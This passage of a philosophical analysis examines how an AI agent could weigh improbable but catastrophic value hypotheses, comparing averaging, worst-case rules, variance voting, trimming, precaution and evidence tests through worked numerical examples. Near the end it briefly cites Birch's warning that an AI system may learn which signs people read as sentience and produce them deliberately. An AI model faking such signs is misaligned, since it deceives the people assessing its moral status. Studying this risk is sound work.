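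MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that limits on value make choices depend oddly on the past and lead to bizarre advice near the limit. For example, if past suffering had already brought the world's total value close to the lower limit, preventing another atrocity would be worth almost nothing.

An averaging agent with capped scores also has an implicit cutoff. If Bold gains about 10 points on every other hypothesis and losses are capped at a million points, a hypothesis with a credence below about 0.00001 cannot stop the agent from choosing Bold.

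### Comparing losses between hypotheses

All these rules assume that we can compare a loss on H3 with a loss on H4. But a value hypothesis usually fixes its scores only up to a choice of zero and unit, just as the same temperatures can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The running example sets the zero by giving Nothing a score of 0, but leaves the unit open. If we divide all of H4's scores by 1,000, H4 still ranks every action and gamble the same way, but its loss falls to 100,000, and that loss multiplied by its credence falls to 0.1. At k = 50 the agent then excludes H4 and chooses Modest. If we instead divide H3's scores by 1,000, the agent excludes H3 and chooses Bold.

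Economists have a similar problem when they add up the welfare of different people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) holds that utilities are comparable exactly when they can be expressed in a common unit, and shows that even utilities measured in money at common prices can fail this test. An agent that learns values by inferring a reward function from people's behaviour does not observe a unit either. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) points out that the scale of the true reward is unknown and that candidate rewards must be rescaled to compare them fairly.

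We might look for something that two hypotheses value equally and use it as the unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this idea on utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one life saved looks like a natural unit.

The exchange rate between prioritarian and utilitarian units depends on whose life we use to set it. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals between 16 and 17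 utilitarian ones.

### Rescaling every hypothesis from 0 to 1

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available action as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. We can do this by rescaling each hypothesis's scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Bold | Modest | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.099 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
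| H3 | 0.000999 | 0 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| H4 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 | 0.99999999 |
| Average | | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 |

H3 no longer keeps an averaging agent from choosing Bold. If H1 and H3 were the only hypotheses, the agent would need a credence of about 29 per cent in H3 to switch from Bold to Modest. A severity-dependent cutoff cannot fix this, because the gap between the best and worst actions is now 1 on every hypothesis. Whether a hypothesis passes the cutoff therefore depends only on its credence, as with an ordinary floor.

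The worst-case rule can't choose between the actions when it covers all four hypotheses, because every action scores 0 at worst. Bold is last on H3, Modest is last on H4, and Nothing is last on H1 and H2. The rule fails in this way whenever every action comes last on some admitted hypothesis, which becomes more likely as the agent admits more of them. If the cutoff excludes H4, the worst scores are 0 for Bold, 0.6 for Modest and 0 for Nothing, so the agent chooses Modest. The worst-case rule can therefore protect against H3 without comparing the sizes of losses, but only if the cutoff excludes H4.

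This method sets the range within a single choice. We could instead use the best and worst results a theory allows across all possible choices. A choice could then have higher stakes on one theory than on another, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this can bring domination back.

In their example, Sophie could lie to a murderer to save her family. She has some credence in a theory on which every serious wrong, including lying, is about equally bad. The rest of her credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible result is ten billion people living in agony. If the two theories are given equal ranges of value, the lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001 per cent, the lie then counts as much as a hundred lives of agony, so she should not lie.

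### Giving each theory an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and then averages the results, weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories we cannot compare should have influence in proportion to our credence in them. They make this idea of "equal say" precise in two ways and argue that both lead to equalizing variance.

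Variance voting gives Bold a score of about 1.13, Modest 0.17 and Nothing −1.30 in the running example, with each theory's mean set to zero, so the agent again chooses Bold. A hypothesis with 0.1 per cent of the credence gets about 0.1 per cent of the influence, which keeps it from dominating the decision but also removes the protection the designer wanted.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method only for theories that cannot be compared, and they argue that many can. If H1 and H3 share a unit, equalizing them ignores the fact that far more is at stake on H3. But if we take that fact into account, averaging has the same problem with H4 as before.

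Methods that avoid these comparisons can also do badly over several choices. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization and several similar methods sometimes recommend a series of choices with lower expected value, on every theory the agent finds credible, than the opposite choices.

For example, suppose two theories start out equally credible, and evidence will soon raise the agent's credence in one of them to 60 per cent. The agent can then accept an offer that would gain 1 point on the favoured theory but lose 10 points on the other. With only two options, accepting and declining, both theories have the same spread after rescaling, so the agent follows the favoured one and accepts. Whichever theory is true, the evidence had a 60 per cent chance of favouring it and a 40 per cent chance of favouring the other. The expected result on either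 theory is therefore 0.6 − 4, a loss of 3.4 points, which the agent could have avoided by always declining.

### Infinite wrongs and uncertain scales

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the most extreme form of fanaticism with a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a little credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he averages the values the two theories assign to lying, weighted by his credence in each, he must not lie, however small his credence in absolutism.

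They reject the suggestion that Doug should give absolutism no credence, since he can imagine evidence that would make him take it seriously. They also think he can't simply accept the result, because he should have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and some in theories on which each option is infinitely right. The average for every option is then undefined, so Doug can't use averaging to choose between them.

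They mainly reply that uncertainty about facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists, raises the same problem, and that a solution there will probably also work for moral uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of averaging over moral theories, but they do not think anyone has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

They also suggest that Doug should be unsure how the two theories compare. Perhaps lying is equally bad on both theories, and saving lives has only infinitesimal value by comparison on absolutism. The ten lives then matter much more than the lie on utilitarianism, but not infinitely more. In their example, lying gains 99 units on this version of utilitarianism and loses 1 on absolutism, so Doug should lie if his credence in this version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

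With finite stakes, uncertainty about scale favours whichever hypothesis might have the largest unit, so a small probability of an enormous scale has the same effect as a small probability of an enormous loss. Suppose there is an even chance that H4's loss is 100 points instead of 100,000,000. Its expected loss is still about 50 million, so H4 keeps half its influence. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that H1's unit is a million times larger than we thought. This adds about 90,000 points to Bold's average, far more than H3 takes away, so the agent chooses Bold.

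### Trolley problems in a grid world

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests some of these methods on agents trained by reward. The agents moved around a small grid in which a runaway trolley was about to hit X people. An agent could divert the trolley onto one person by standing on a switch. Under the utilitarian theory, the agent lost 1 point for each person harmed. Under the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, only harm the agent caused counted, so the agent lost 1 point for using the switch and none for doing nothing.

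Ecoffet and Lehman first had an agent average the theories' scores, weighted by credence, and then multiplied the deontological scores by ten. The rescaling doesn't change what deontology recommends, but it changed what the agent did. With five people on the track, an averaging agent leaves the switch alone only if its credence in deontology is more than 80 per cent on the original scale, or more than about 29 per cent on the larger one.

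They then tried two methods that do not depend on the scale. In Nash voting, each theory has a program that casts votes from a limited budget to get the best result according to that theory, and the votes are weighted by the credence in the theory. With a single trolley problem, each program used its whole budget on its preferred action, so the more credible theory always won, regardless of the number of people on the track. The stakes mattered when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, because a program could then benefit from saving votes for the second problem.

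Variance voting, with the spread averaged over many situations, responded to the stakes even in a single problem. The more people there were on the track, the less credence in utilitarianism the agent needed to use the switch. Variance voting also produced a compromise in a harder problem, where Nash voting almost always chose the action that ranked highest under one theory.

But variance voting was sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it often made the agent do nothing instead of using the switch. The doomsday score widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one victim and five almost disappears. If we rescale within a single choice with five people on the track, adding the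 doomsday action raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch from 50 to about 89 per cent.

The same distortion can defeat the worst-case rule. Suppose the agent in the running example admits H1, H2 and H3, rescales each to run from 0 to 1, and so chooses Modest. We then add a fourth action, Ruin, which scores 0 on H1 and H2 and −100 billion on H3. Ruin becomes the worst action on H3, so Bold's score there rises from 0 to about 0.999999, although Bold is still catastrophic on H3. Bold now has the highest worst-case score, so the agent chooses it.

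Removing obviously bad options first would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday and has a small credence would bring the option back.

They also reject choosing a theory at random in proportion to credence. Suppose a theory with 0.1 per cent of the credence strongly favours shutting down the internet forever, and all the others treat this as a disaster. An agent that chooses a theory this way at every step has about a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

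These experiments show how the methods behave more than how well they would protect anyone. Each variant had one training run, the main comparisons used only two theories, and X was never above 10. The internet button is a thought experiment, so no trained agent faced a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes.

### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define the problem. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left has a 50% chance of containing four people.

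| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Average | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right room because of a theory with 1 per cent of the credence. Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that override all the others in ranking the actions. They prove that averaging and the worst-case rule are both k-fanatical, however small k is.

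They propose a trimmed average, which works like tail discounting but removes theories instead of outcomes. For each action, the robot drops the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k, and does the same with the highest-scoring ones. With k at 0.1, deontology drops out and the robot enters the left room. This method prevents any group of theories with a total credence of k or less from dominating the decision, but a group with slightly more can still dominate.

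In the running example, trimming at k = 0.0001 removes H4 when the agent evaluates Modest but keeps H3 when it evaluates Bold. Modest then averages 5.9 and Bold about −90, so the agent chooses Modest. The agent still chooses Modest if H3 consists of 1,000 variants, because trimming removes only 100 of them and the rest bring Bold's average to about −80. A floor of 0.0001 would exclude all 1,000. But trimming, like the floor, depends on an exact value of k.

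The median avoids domination completely, because a group of theories with less than half the credence can never control it. But if one theory has more than half, the median ignores the others whatever is at stake, so the agent would choose Bold. Szabo and colleagues suggest that the best solution is probably a compromise with moderate trimming. Their theorems assume that the theories already share a scale.

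Other recent systems change the priorities or the credences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories, so that any result on a higher-ranked theory takes priority over results on a lower one. This needs no exchange rate, but H3 can only break ties if H1 ranks above it, and it decides almost everything if it ranks first. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts credences to the situation, so that a theory's credence before rescaling cannot exceed the credence of any relevant feature of the context. This could make H4 less credible in a particular case, but if the agent then averages across theories, a large enough loss under H4 can offset any reduction that leaves H4 some credence.

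### Chichilnisky's axioms

The economist Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, starts from the opposite worry, that averaging pays too little attention to rare disasters such as extreme climate change. She proposes three requirements for ranking risky options:

1. The ranking depends linearly and continuously on the scores of the outcomes.
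2. It is sensitive to events of low probability.
3. It is sensitive to events of high probability.

A ranking fails the second requirement if, for every pair of options, there is a probability threshold such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than the threshold can never reverse the pair's order. Chichilnisky proves that ranking options by their average score fails this requirement when scores have a limit. If no score can be further than K from zero and two options' averages differ by d, changing the outcomes of events with a total probability below d/(6K) cannot reverse their order. With a limit of 100,000,000 and a difference of 6 points, this threshold is 1 in 100 million.

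H3 and H4 are both far more probable than that. The threshold also varies with the options, so there is no particular small probability that an averaging agent ignores in every choice. Her second requirement therefore concerns probabilities that shrink without limit, while the designer's problem concerns a hypothesis with a fixed credence, such as 0.000999.

According to her main theorem, every ranking that meets the three requirements has the form

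λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × (a term for extreme events),

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. In her simplest example, the possible states form an endless list, and the second term is the value that the scores approach further and further down the list. It gives no weight to any single state, or to any finite number of them.

To test this on a hypothesis that involves grave harm, suppose the nth hypothesis has a credence of 1/2ⁿ and λ is 0.9. Doing nothing scores 0. An action scores 10, except on certain hypotheses, where it scores −1,000.

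| Where the action loses 1,000 | Total credence | Expected value | Extreme term | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10th hypothesis only | About 0.001 | 9.0 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Every hypothesis after the 10th | About 0.001 | 9.0 | −1,000 | −91.9 |
| Every hypothesis after the 1,000th | About 10⁻³⁰¹ | 10.0 | −1,000 | −91.0 |

In the first two rows, the harm is equally likely and equally grave, but the agent acts in the first and refuses in the second. A single hypothesis with H3's credence gets no extra protection. In the third row, hypotheses with a total credence of about 10⁻³⁰¹ stop the agent, which is the domination the designer wanted to avoid. The rule therefore meets neither demand. The running example has only four hypotheses, so the second term has no infinite list to apply to, but if we divided H4 into infinitely many variants, they could control that term.

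Chichilnisky later linked her approach to research on the role of fear in how people perceive catastrophes. In the 2000 paper, she also uses it to explain why many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, by adding an extra penalty for that 1 per cent chance. A designer would want a similar penalty for H3, but the second term cannot provide it unless the 1 per cent event includes the endless part of the list.

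The designer could replace the second term with the lowest score on any hypothesis. With λ at 0.9, Modest would then lose about 10 million points because of H4, and the agent would do nothing. Capping losses at 1,000 does not help, because Bold and Modest then have the same lowest score and the agent never chooses Modest. It chooses either Bold or Nothing, depending on λ.

Chichilnisky's practical example is more useful. An electricity company maximizes its expected output while minimizing the probability of a blackout. She says this satisfies her axioms, but that seems mistaken if the company subtracts a fixed penalty times the probability of a blackout, because the result is still an average of bounded scores, which her own proof excludes.

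Even so, this version handles the running example. Suppose the agent replaces the losses on H3 and H4 with a fixed penalty of 10,000 points for any catastrophe. Bold then averages about −0.2 and Modest about 5.9, so the agent chooses Modest. But a fixed penalty also caps severity, so it too creates a hidden floor. With this penalty, no hypothesis with a credence below about 0.0006 can make the agent give up Modest for Nothing, however terrible the harm.

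## Asking for evidence as well as credence

The credences in the running example have so far helped the designer, because the agent finds H3 about a thousand times as credible as H4. Suppose we swap these two credences, so that H4 has 0.000999 and H3 has 0.000001, and leave all the scores unchanged.

| Admitted set | Worst for Bold | Worst for Modest | Worst for Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
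| H1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Bold |
| H1, H2 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Bold |
| H1, H2, H4 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 0 | Bold |
| All four | −100,000 | −100,000,000 | 0 | Nothing |

The floor, the mass cutoff and the relative cutoff all admit hypotheses in order of credence, highest first, so they can produce only these four sets (or an empty one, if the floor is above 0.9). The agent therefore chooses Bold or Nothing, never Modest. Loosening the cutoff admits the hypothesis that counts against the safer plan before the one that counts against the dangerous plan.

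A severity-dependent rule doesn't help, because H4 now has both the higher credence and the greater loss. Credence times loss is 99,900 for H4 and 0.1 for H3. Any rule that admits H3 must also admit H4, provided that higher credence and greater loss never count against admitting a hypothesis. Averaging over all four hypotheses gives Bold about 9.7 and Modest about −99,894, so an averaging agent chooses Bold too.

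A designer who still wants the agent to heed H3 and ignore H4 therefore has to use some fact about them other than their credences and scores. The obvious candidate is the evidence for each.

### Whether credence already covers the evidence

A Bayesian, who thinks that an agent should take account of evidence only by updating its credences, will object that this counts the evidence twice, because the posterior already reflects everything the agent has observed. We called H4 far-fetched because its credence was one in a million. Its credence is now nearly one in a thousand, which makes it about as credible as H3 was when the designer insisted on heeding H3. If the designer still finds H4 ridiculous, she should lower its credence, and then an ordinary cutoff will work again.

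The usual reply is that equal credences can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, compare two coins. We have the best possible evidence that the first is fair, but we know only that the second has either two heads or two tails. Our credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. After we see one toss of each, our credence in heads stays at 0.5 for the first coin but moves to 0 or 1 for the second.

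The swapped credences could easily arise in an agent that favours simple hypotheses. Suppose Bold drains a marsh, and Modest leaves the marsh alone and digs a straight canal around it. H3 is the hypothesis that the insects in the marsh suffer as they die and that their suffering matters a great deal. H4 is the hypothesis that straight canals are a terrible wrong. H4 is absurd, but its description is short. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting credence, H4 needs to be only ten bits shorter than H3 to start out about a thousand times as credible. If it is twenty bits shorter, it is still about a thousand times as credible after studies of insects have raised H3's credence a thousandfold.

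A Bayesian can answer that such an agent has bad starting credences. That seems right, but the designer can't inspect the agent's starting credence in every hypothesis, and an evidence test would make her less dependent on those credences.

She might measure the evidence by how far it has moved the agent's credence. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

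In the marsh example, the factor in brackets is about 1,000 for H3 and 1 for H4. If the agent admits every hypothesis with a credence of at least 0.01 or a factor of at least 100, it admits H1, H2 and H3 and chooses Modest, as the designer wanted.

Pascal's mugger also passes this test. Suppose the agent's credence that a given stranger has magic powers, and will kill multitudes unless it pays him, is 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose also that such a stranger would announce the threat in half of his encounters, and an ordinary stranger in one in a million. The announcement then raises the agent's credence by a factor of 500,000. That credence is still only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but by this measure the threat has far more support than H3. The designer wants evidence that a liar could not produce just by talking, so she has to judge the kind of evidence as well as the amount.

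It is also unclear whether weak evidence should raise or lower a cutoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson note that some people argue a risk-averse decision-maker should be more cautious when she has less confidence in her probabilities. That could mean lowering the threshold below which she ignores a risk, whereas the designer wants to raise it for H4. Both can be reasonable. We take more care with a new drug that doctors have tried on only ten people than with an old drug that harms one patient in ten thousand, because we have little evidence about the new drug but good evidence that drugs sometimes harm people. Nobody has comparable evidence that the shape of a canal can be a moral catastrophe.

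### Precaution and realistic threats

A similar dispute arises in environmental policy. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that we should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it is real. Asbestos is a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded such dangers for lack of proof, and by the time scientists had established the link to harm, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

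The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that precaution should mean the worst-case rule, but only under four conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the worst-case rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
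4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Suppose the agent's credences are insecure and the designer cares little about the few extra points from Bold. If H3 is realistic and H4 is not, Gardiner's conditions support Modest, whichever hypothesis has the higher credence. But only the fourth condition, that threats be realistic, distinguishes the two hypotheses here, and the designer still needs a way to tell which threats meet it. Gardiner thinks his principle matches our intuitions about core cases such as climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of separate practices from navigation match them better.

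Without a condition like the fourth, a precautionary principle can justify almost any action. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports that Neil Manson made this objection in 2002 to a version that requires precautions against any merely possible catastrophe. Pascal's wager has the same form, recommending belief in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, any precaution might itself cause a catastrophe.

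The worst-case rule has this problem if the agent admits every conceivable hypothesis. Suppose it adds H5, with a credence of one in a billion. If H5 is true, doing nothing loses a billion points and the other actions score 0. The worst scores are now −100,000 for Bold, −100 million for Modest and −1 billion for Nothing. The agent chooses Bold only because the hypothesis against it predicts the smallest loss.

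Turner and Hartzell point out that a strict standard of evidence has the opposite problem. The principle is meant to guide us when the science is uncertain, and it can't do that if it applies only once we have good evidence of harm.

Resnik, another defender of precaution discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, looks for a middle way. He would require a threat to be plausible, but he accepts that we may find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. His criteria include coherence, explanatory power, precedent, analogy and simplicity. The designer needs this kind of test because H3 could pass it at a credence of one in a million while H4 fails at one in a thousand. Analogy favours H3, since insects resemble animals that we already believe can suffer. But simplicity favours H4, so she would also have to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

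Steel offers a procedure for setting the standard. The decision-maker chooses a safety target, then the least demanding standard of knowledge at which the principle does not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose the target is never to risk losing more than 1,000 points, and the standard is a minimum credence. With all five hypotheses admitted, the principle forbids every action. Once the decision-maker drops H5, the principle permits Nothing but forbids Bold and Modest. The principle is now consistent, so the procedure stops there, even though H4 still rules out Modest.

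### Risks too small to count

Many writers on risk accept a further rule, called *de minimis*, under which we may disregard any risk below a threshold, such as a lifetime probability of one in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no such threshold makes sense unless we know how many people face the risk. In a population of 10²⁰, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for each person would result in about 100 million deaths.

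If the threshold depends on the population, we have to decide which population to consider. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death. A town of 1,000 people has about a 0.1 per cent chance of a single death and might ignore it, but ten thousand such towns can expect about ten deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the rule either leads regulators to ignore nearly certain deaths or requires them to add up risks over the whole population and far into the future, which no one can do. This dilemma is a weaker objection to a cutoff for value hypotheses because, as with the pesticide discussed earlier, repeating an action does not make the hypothesis against it more credible.

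One version of the rule uses a test of evidence instead of a number, letting us ignore a risk if science could never establish whether the harm had occurred. Hansson's counterexample has three substances, each of which raises the chance of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from almost zero, so if 1,000 people take it, we can identify the five or so it kills. The second raises it from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and we can tell that about five of the 15 deaths are extra, but not which five. The third raises it from 10 to 10.5 per cent, and we can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. The harm is the same in all three cases. A designer who tests for evidence could make a similar mistake, because how easily we can detect a harm depends on more than how bad it is.

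Rules that ignore small risks completely face another objection. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, although the safer one is clearly better. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones, but *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* argues that the objection applies to his version too. It also applies to a cutoff based on evidence. Using the excluded hypotheses to break ties would make the agent pick the safer paint only when the two were otherwise equally good. If the safer paint cost a cent more, the agent would pick the other one.

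Defenders of the rule, such as Aven and Seif, consider it useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren reply in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). They had already argued in an earlier paper that making the threshold depend on how much we know does not help, because the same problems arise at every level of knowledge that has a threshold.

### The mugger and the long shot

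*Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers, each of which costs only pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord promises that if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but he would accept the second and walk away from the first. We can even suppose that both have a one-in-a-million chance of saving the same number of people, so that neither probability nor stakes can explain why he treats them differently.

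He explains that magic, unlike snow in Los Angeles, is incompatible with how we think the world works. He first considers ignoring any outcome too distant from the actual world, measuring distance by how much we would have to change our understanding if the outcome happened. But we may be unsure which understanding is right. In his example, an agent has three models of the world and averages the distances, weighting each by its credence in that model.

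| | Model 1 (0.49) | Model 2 (0.49) | Model 3 (0.02) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event 3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

If the agent ignores distances above 100, it ignores events 1 and 3 and treats event 2 as certain, although the only model that supports event 2 has a credence of 2 per cent. Kaczmarek therefore revises the rule so that we may ignore an outcome if the models that allow it have a tiny combined credence. Snow is possible on our best models of the weather, so it counts however unlikely it is.

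This separates the two offers, and adding up the models' credences avoids some of the trouble with dividing a hypothesis. But it does not help with the swapped example. Value hypotheses are models too, so the agent would again compare their credences and ignore H3 before H4.

A more useful difference is where the probabilities come from. We could check an estimate against weather records for Los Angeles, which people kept long before the warlord made her offer. The only evidence for the magic comes from a man who profits if we believe him, and he can easily enlarge his promise. The same distinction applies to H3 and H4 if biologists with no stake in the canal have studied whether insects suffer. It doesn't protect us from every deception, since the warlord could be lying about the medicine, as Kaczmarek concedes.

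### Beings that may be sentient

H3 in the marsh example is partly a hypothesis about which beings can suffer, and philosophers have proposed cutoffs for this question. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Some of them have proposed quite different tests elsewhere.

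Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think we should give a being some moral consideration if, given the evidence, it has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. They chose this figure to be generous to sceptics, and think the right threshold is much lower. They also distinguish the chance that a being matters from the chance that an action harms it. If each is one in 40, the chance of harming a being that matters is one in 1,600. Someone who uses their threshold might ignore that harm, but would still have to consider the being in other choices.

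In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) defines a sentient being as one that can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two requirements, neither of which sets a numerical threshold. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for us to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. A being that falls short is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch classifies adult insects as candidates, and insect larvae, spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

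The two tests can give different results. Suppose someone has a credence of 1 in 500 that every physical object is conscious. She has to consider stones under the probability test but not under Birch's test, because we have no evidence about what would be good or bad for a stone.

The main worry about a low threshold is that vast numbers of unlikely minds could outweigh everyone else. Suppose there are ten quadrillion small computer programs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious and each able, if conscious, to suffer a thousandth as much as a person. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of ten billion people, more than are now alive. Once the hypothesis passes the threshold, a worst-case agent ignores the one-in-a-thousand chance and gives the programs as much weight as ten trillion people.

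Sebo and Long acknowledge that we might sacrifice real interests for the sake of beings that have none. They reply that we can exclude beings below the threshold, give less weight to beings that are less likely to be conscious or have less capacity for welfare, and look for policies that benefit everyone. They add that people may give some priority to their own needs, partly because they have to look after themselves to help others. The first two replies do not remove the problem, because the programs in the example meet the threshold and the calculation has already reduced their weight twice. Letting people prioritize their own needs helps more, but this is a limit on what morality can demand of people, and an artificial agent has no obvious claim to it.

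Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. None of these categories gives us a number to multiply. For candidates, he wants citizens' panels or similar bodies to debate which precautions are proportionate. For example, he thinks it proportionate to ban boiling animals alive without stunning them first, and he can say so without adding up the welfare of every crab. A large number therefore can't automatically determine the decision. But a designer can't write a panel's decision into a program, because nobody can calculate it in advance.

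### Harms without precedent

Evidence tests are weakest against a harm that has never happened. There were early signs that asbestos was harmful, and a new chemical may resemble a known poison. But if a harm has no early signs and resembles no known harm, there may be no evidence for it until it occurs.

The alarms in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem are an extreme case, because nothing the agent observes beforehand can favour them. A designer who required evidence for every hypothesis would exclude every alarm and lose the theorem's protection.

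Evidence for hypotheses about value may never arrive. Biologists can find out whether insects avoid injury, but not whether their suffering matters. An agent that learns values from people's behaviour will also find little support for a hypothesis that condemns something nearly everyone does, because it will take their conduct as evidence that the practice is acceptable, even if the whole society is wrong.

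Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, but when she could communicate again, she reported that the suction through her mouth had been painful and frightening. No one could have obtained this decisive evidence at the time, but her clinicians could have drawn on what we know about people in general. Birch proposes that doctors give such patients pain relief whenever they show signs that would indicate pain in a conscious patient. An evidence test should therefore accept evidence from similar cases, which again requires a standard of similarity.

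He extends the same idea to future technology with his run-ahead principle, under which rules for AI systems that might become sentient should be stricter than current systems warrant and should take account of credible future developments. The principle therefore covers some harms that have no precedent, but only if someone can credibly forecast them. He also warns that an AI system or its designer may learn which signs people treat as evidence of sentience and produce them deliberately. We should discount any signs we have reason to think were produced this way.

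The choice of test also affects who looks for evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that an activity's proponents may deliberately avoid research if the activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, but have a reason to investigate if they must show that it is safe. An agent allowed to ignore any hypothesis that lacks evidence could have a similar reason not to look for evidence.

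### A question instead of a veto

So far, a hypothesis has either entered the admitted set, where it can veto an action, or had no influence. Writers on precaution allow more than two responses. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, and repairing it afterwards. For Randall, a good response both protects against a threat and produces more evidence about it, and the more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence we should require before adopting it. Birch's investigation priorities similarly allow weak evidence to justify research.

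A designer could apply this to the swapped example with three rules.

- A hypothesis enters the admitted set if its credence is at least 0.01, or if it has independent evidence and a credence of at least 0.000001.
- Any other hypothesis with a credence of at least 0.000001 can make the agent investigate, or ask a person, before it takes an action that would be a catastrophe on that hypothesis.
- The agent ignores the rest.

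The agent admits H1, H2 and H3, so it rejects Bold and prefers Modest. It does not admit H4, but H4 still leads it to ask someone about the canal. If that person sees nothing wrong with straight canals, the agent digs one. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, defers to a mentor when its admitted hypotheses leave it no acceptable policy.

The designer needs to limit how many points the agent will give up for an answer. Suppose that, if H4 is true, an investigation has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of revealing it. An agent that averages would still give up to about 10 points for the investigation, because 0.000999 × 0.0001 × 100,000,000 is about 10. This is more than Modest could gain, and the agent would give up even more if the loss on H4 were larger. If the designer sets the limit at 0.1 points, the agent can lose no more than that because of H4, however terrible the wrong H4 describes.

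Many weak hypotheses can still add up. Ten thousand of them, at 0.1 points each, would subtract 1,000 points. The agent could group related questions or set a total budget, but it would still have to choose which questions to ask. If it ranked them by credence times loss, the most extravagant claims would come first and take up its attention, even though they could no longer stop it from acting.

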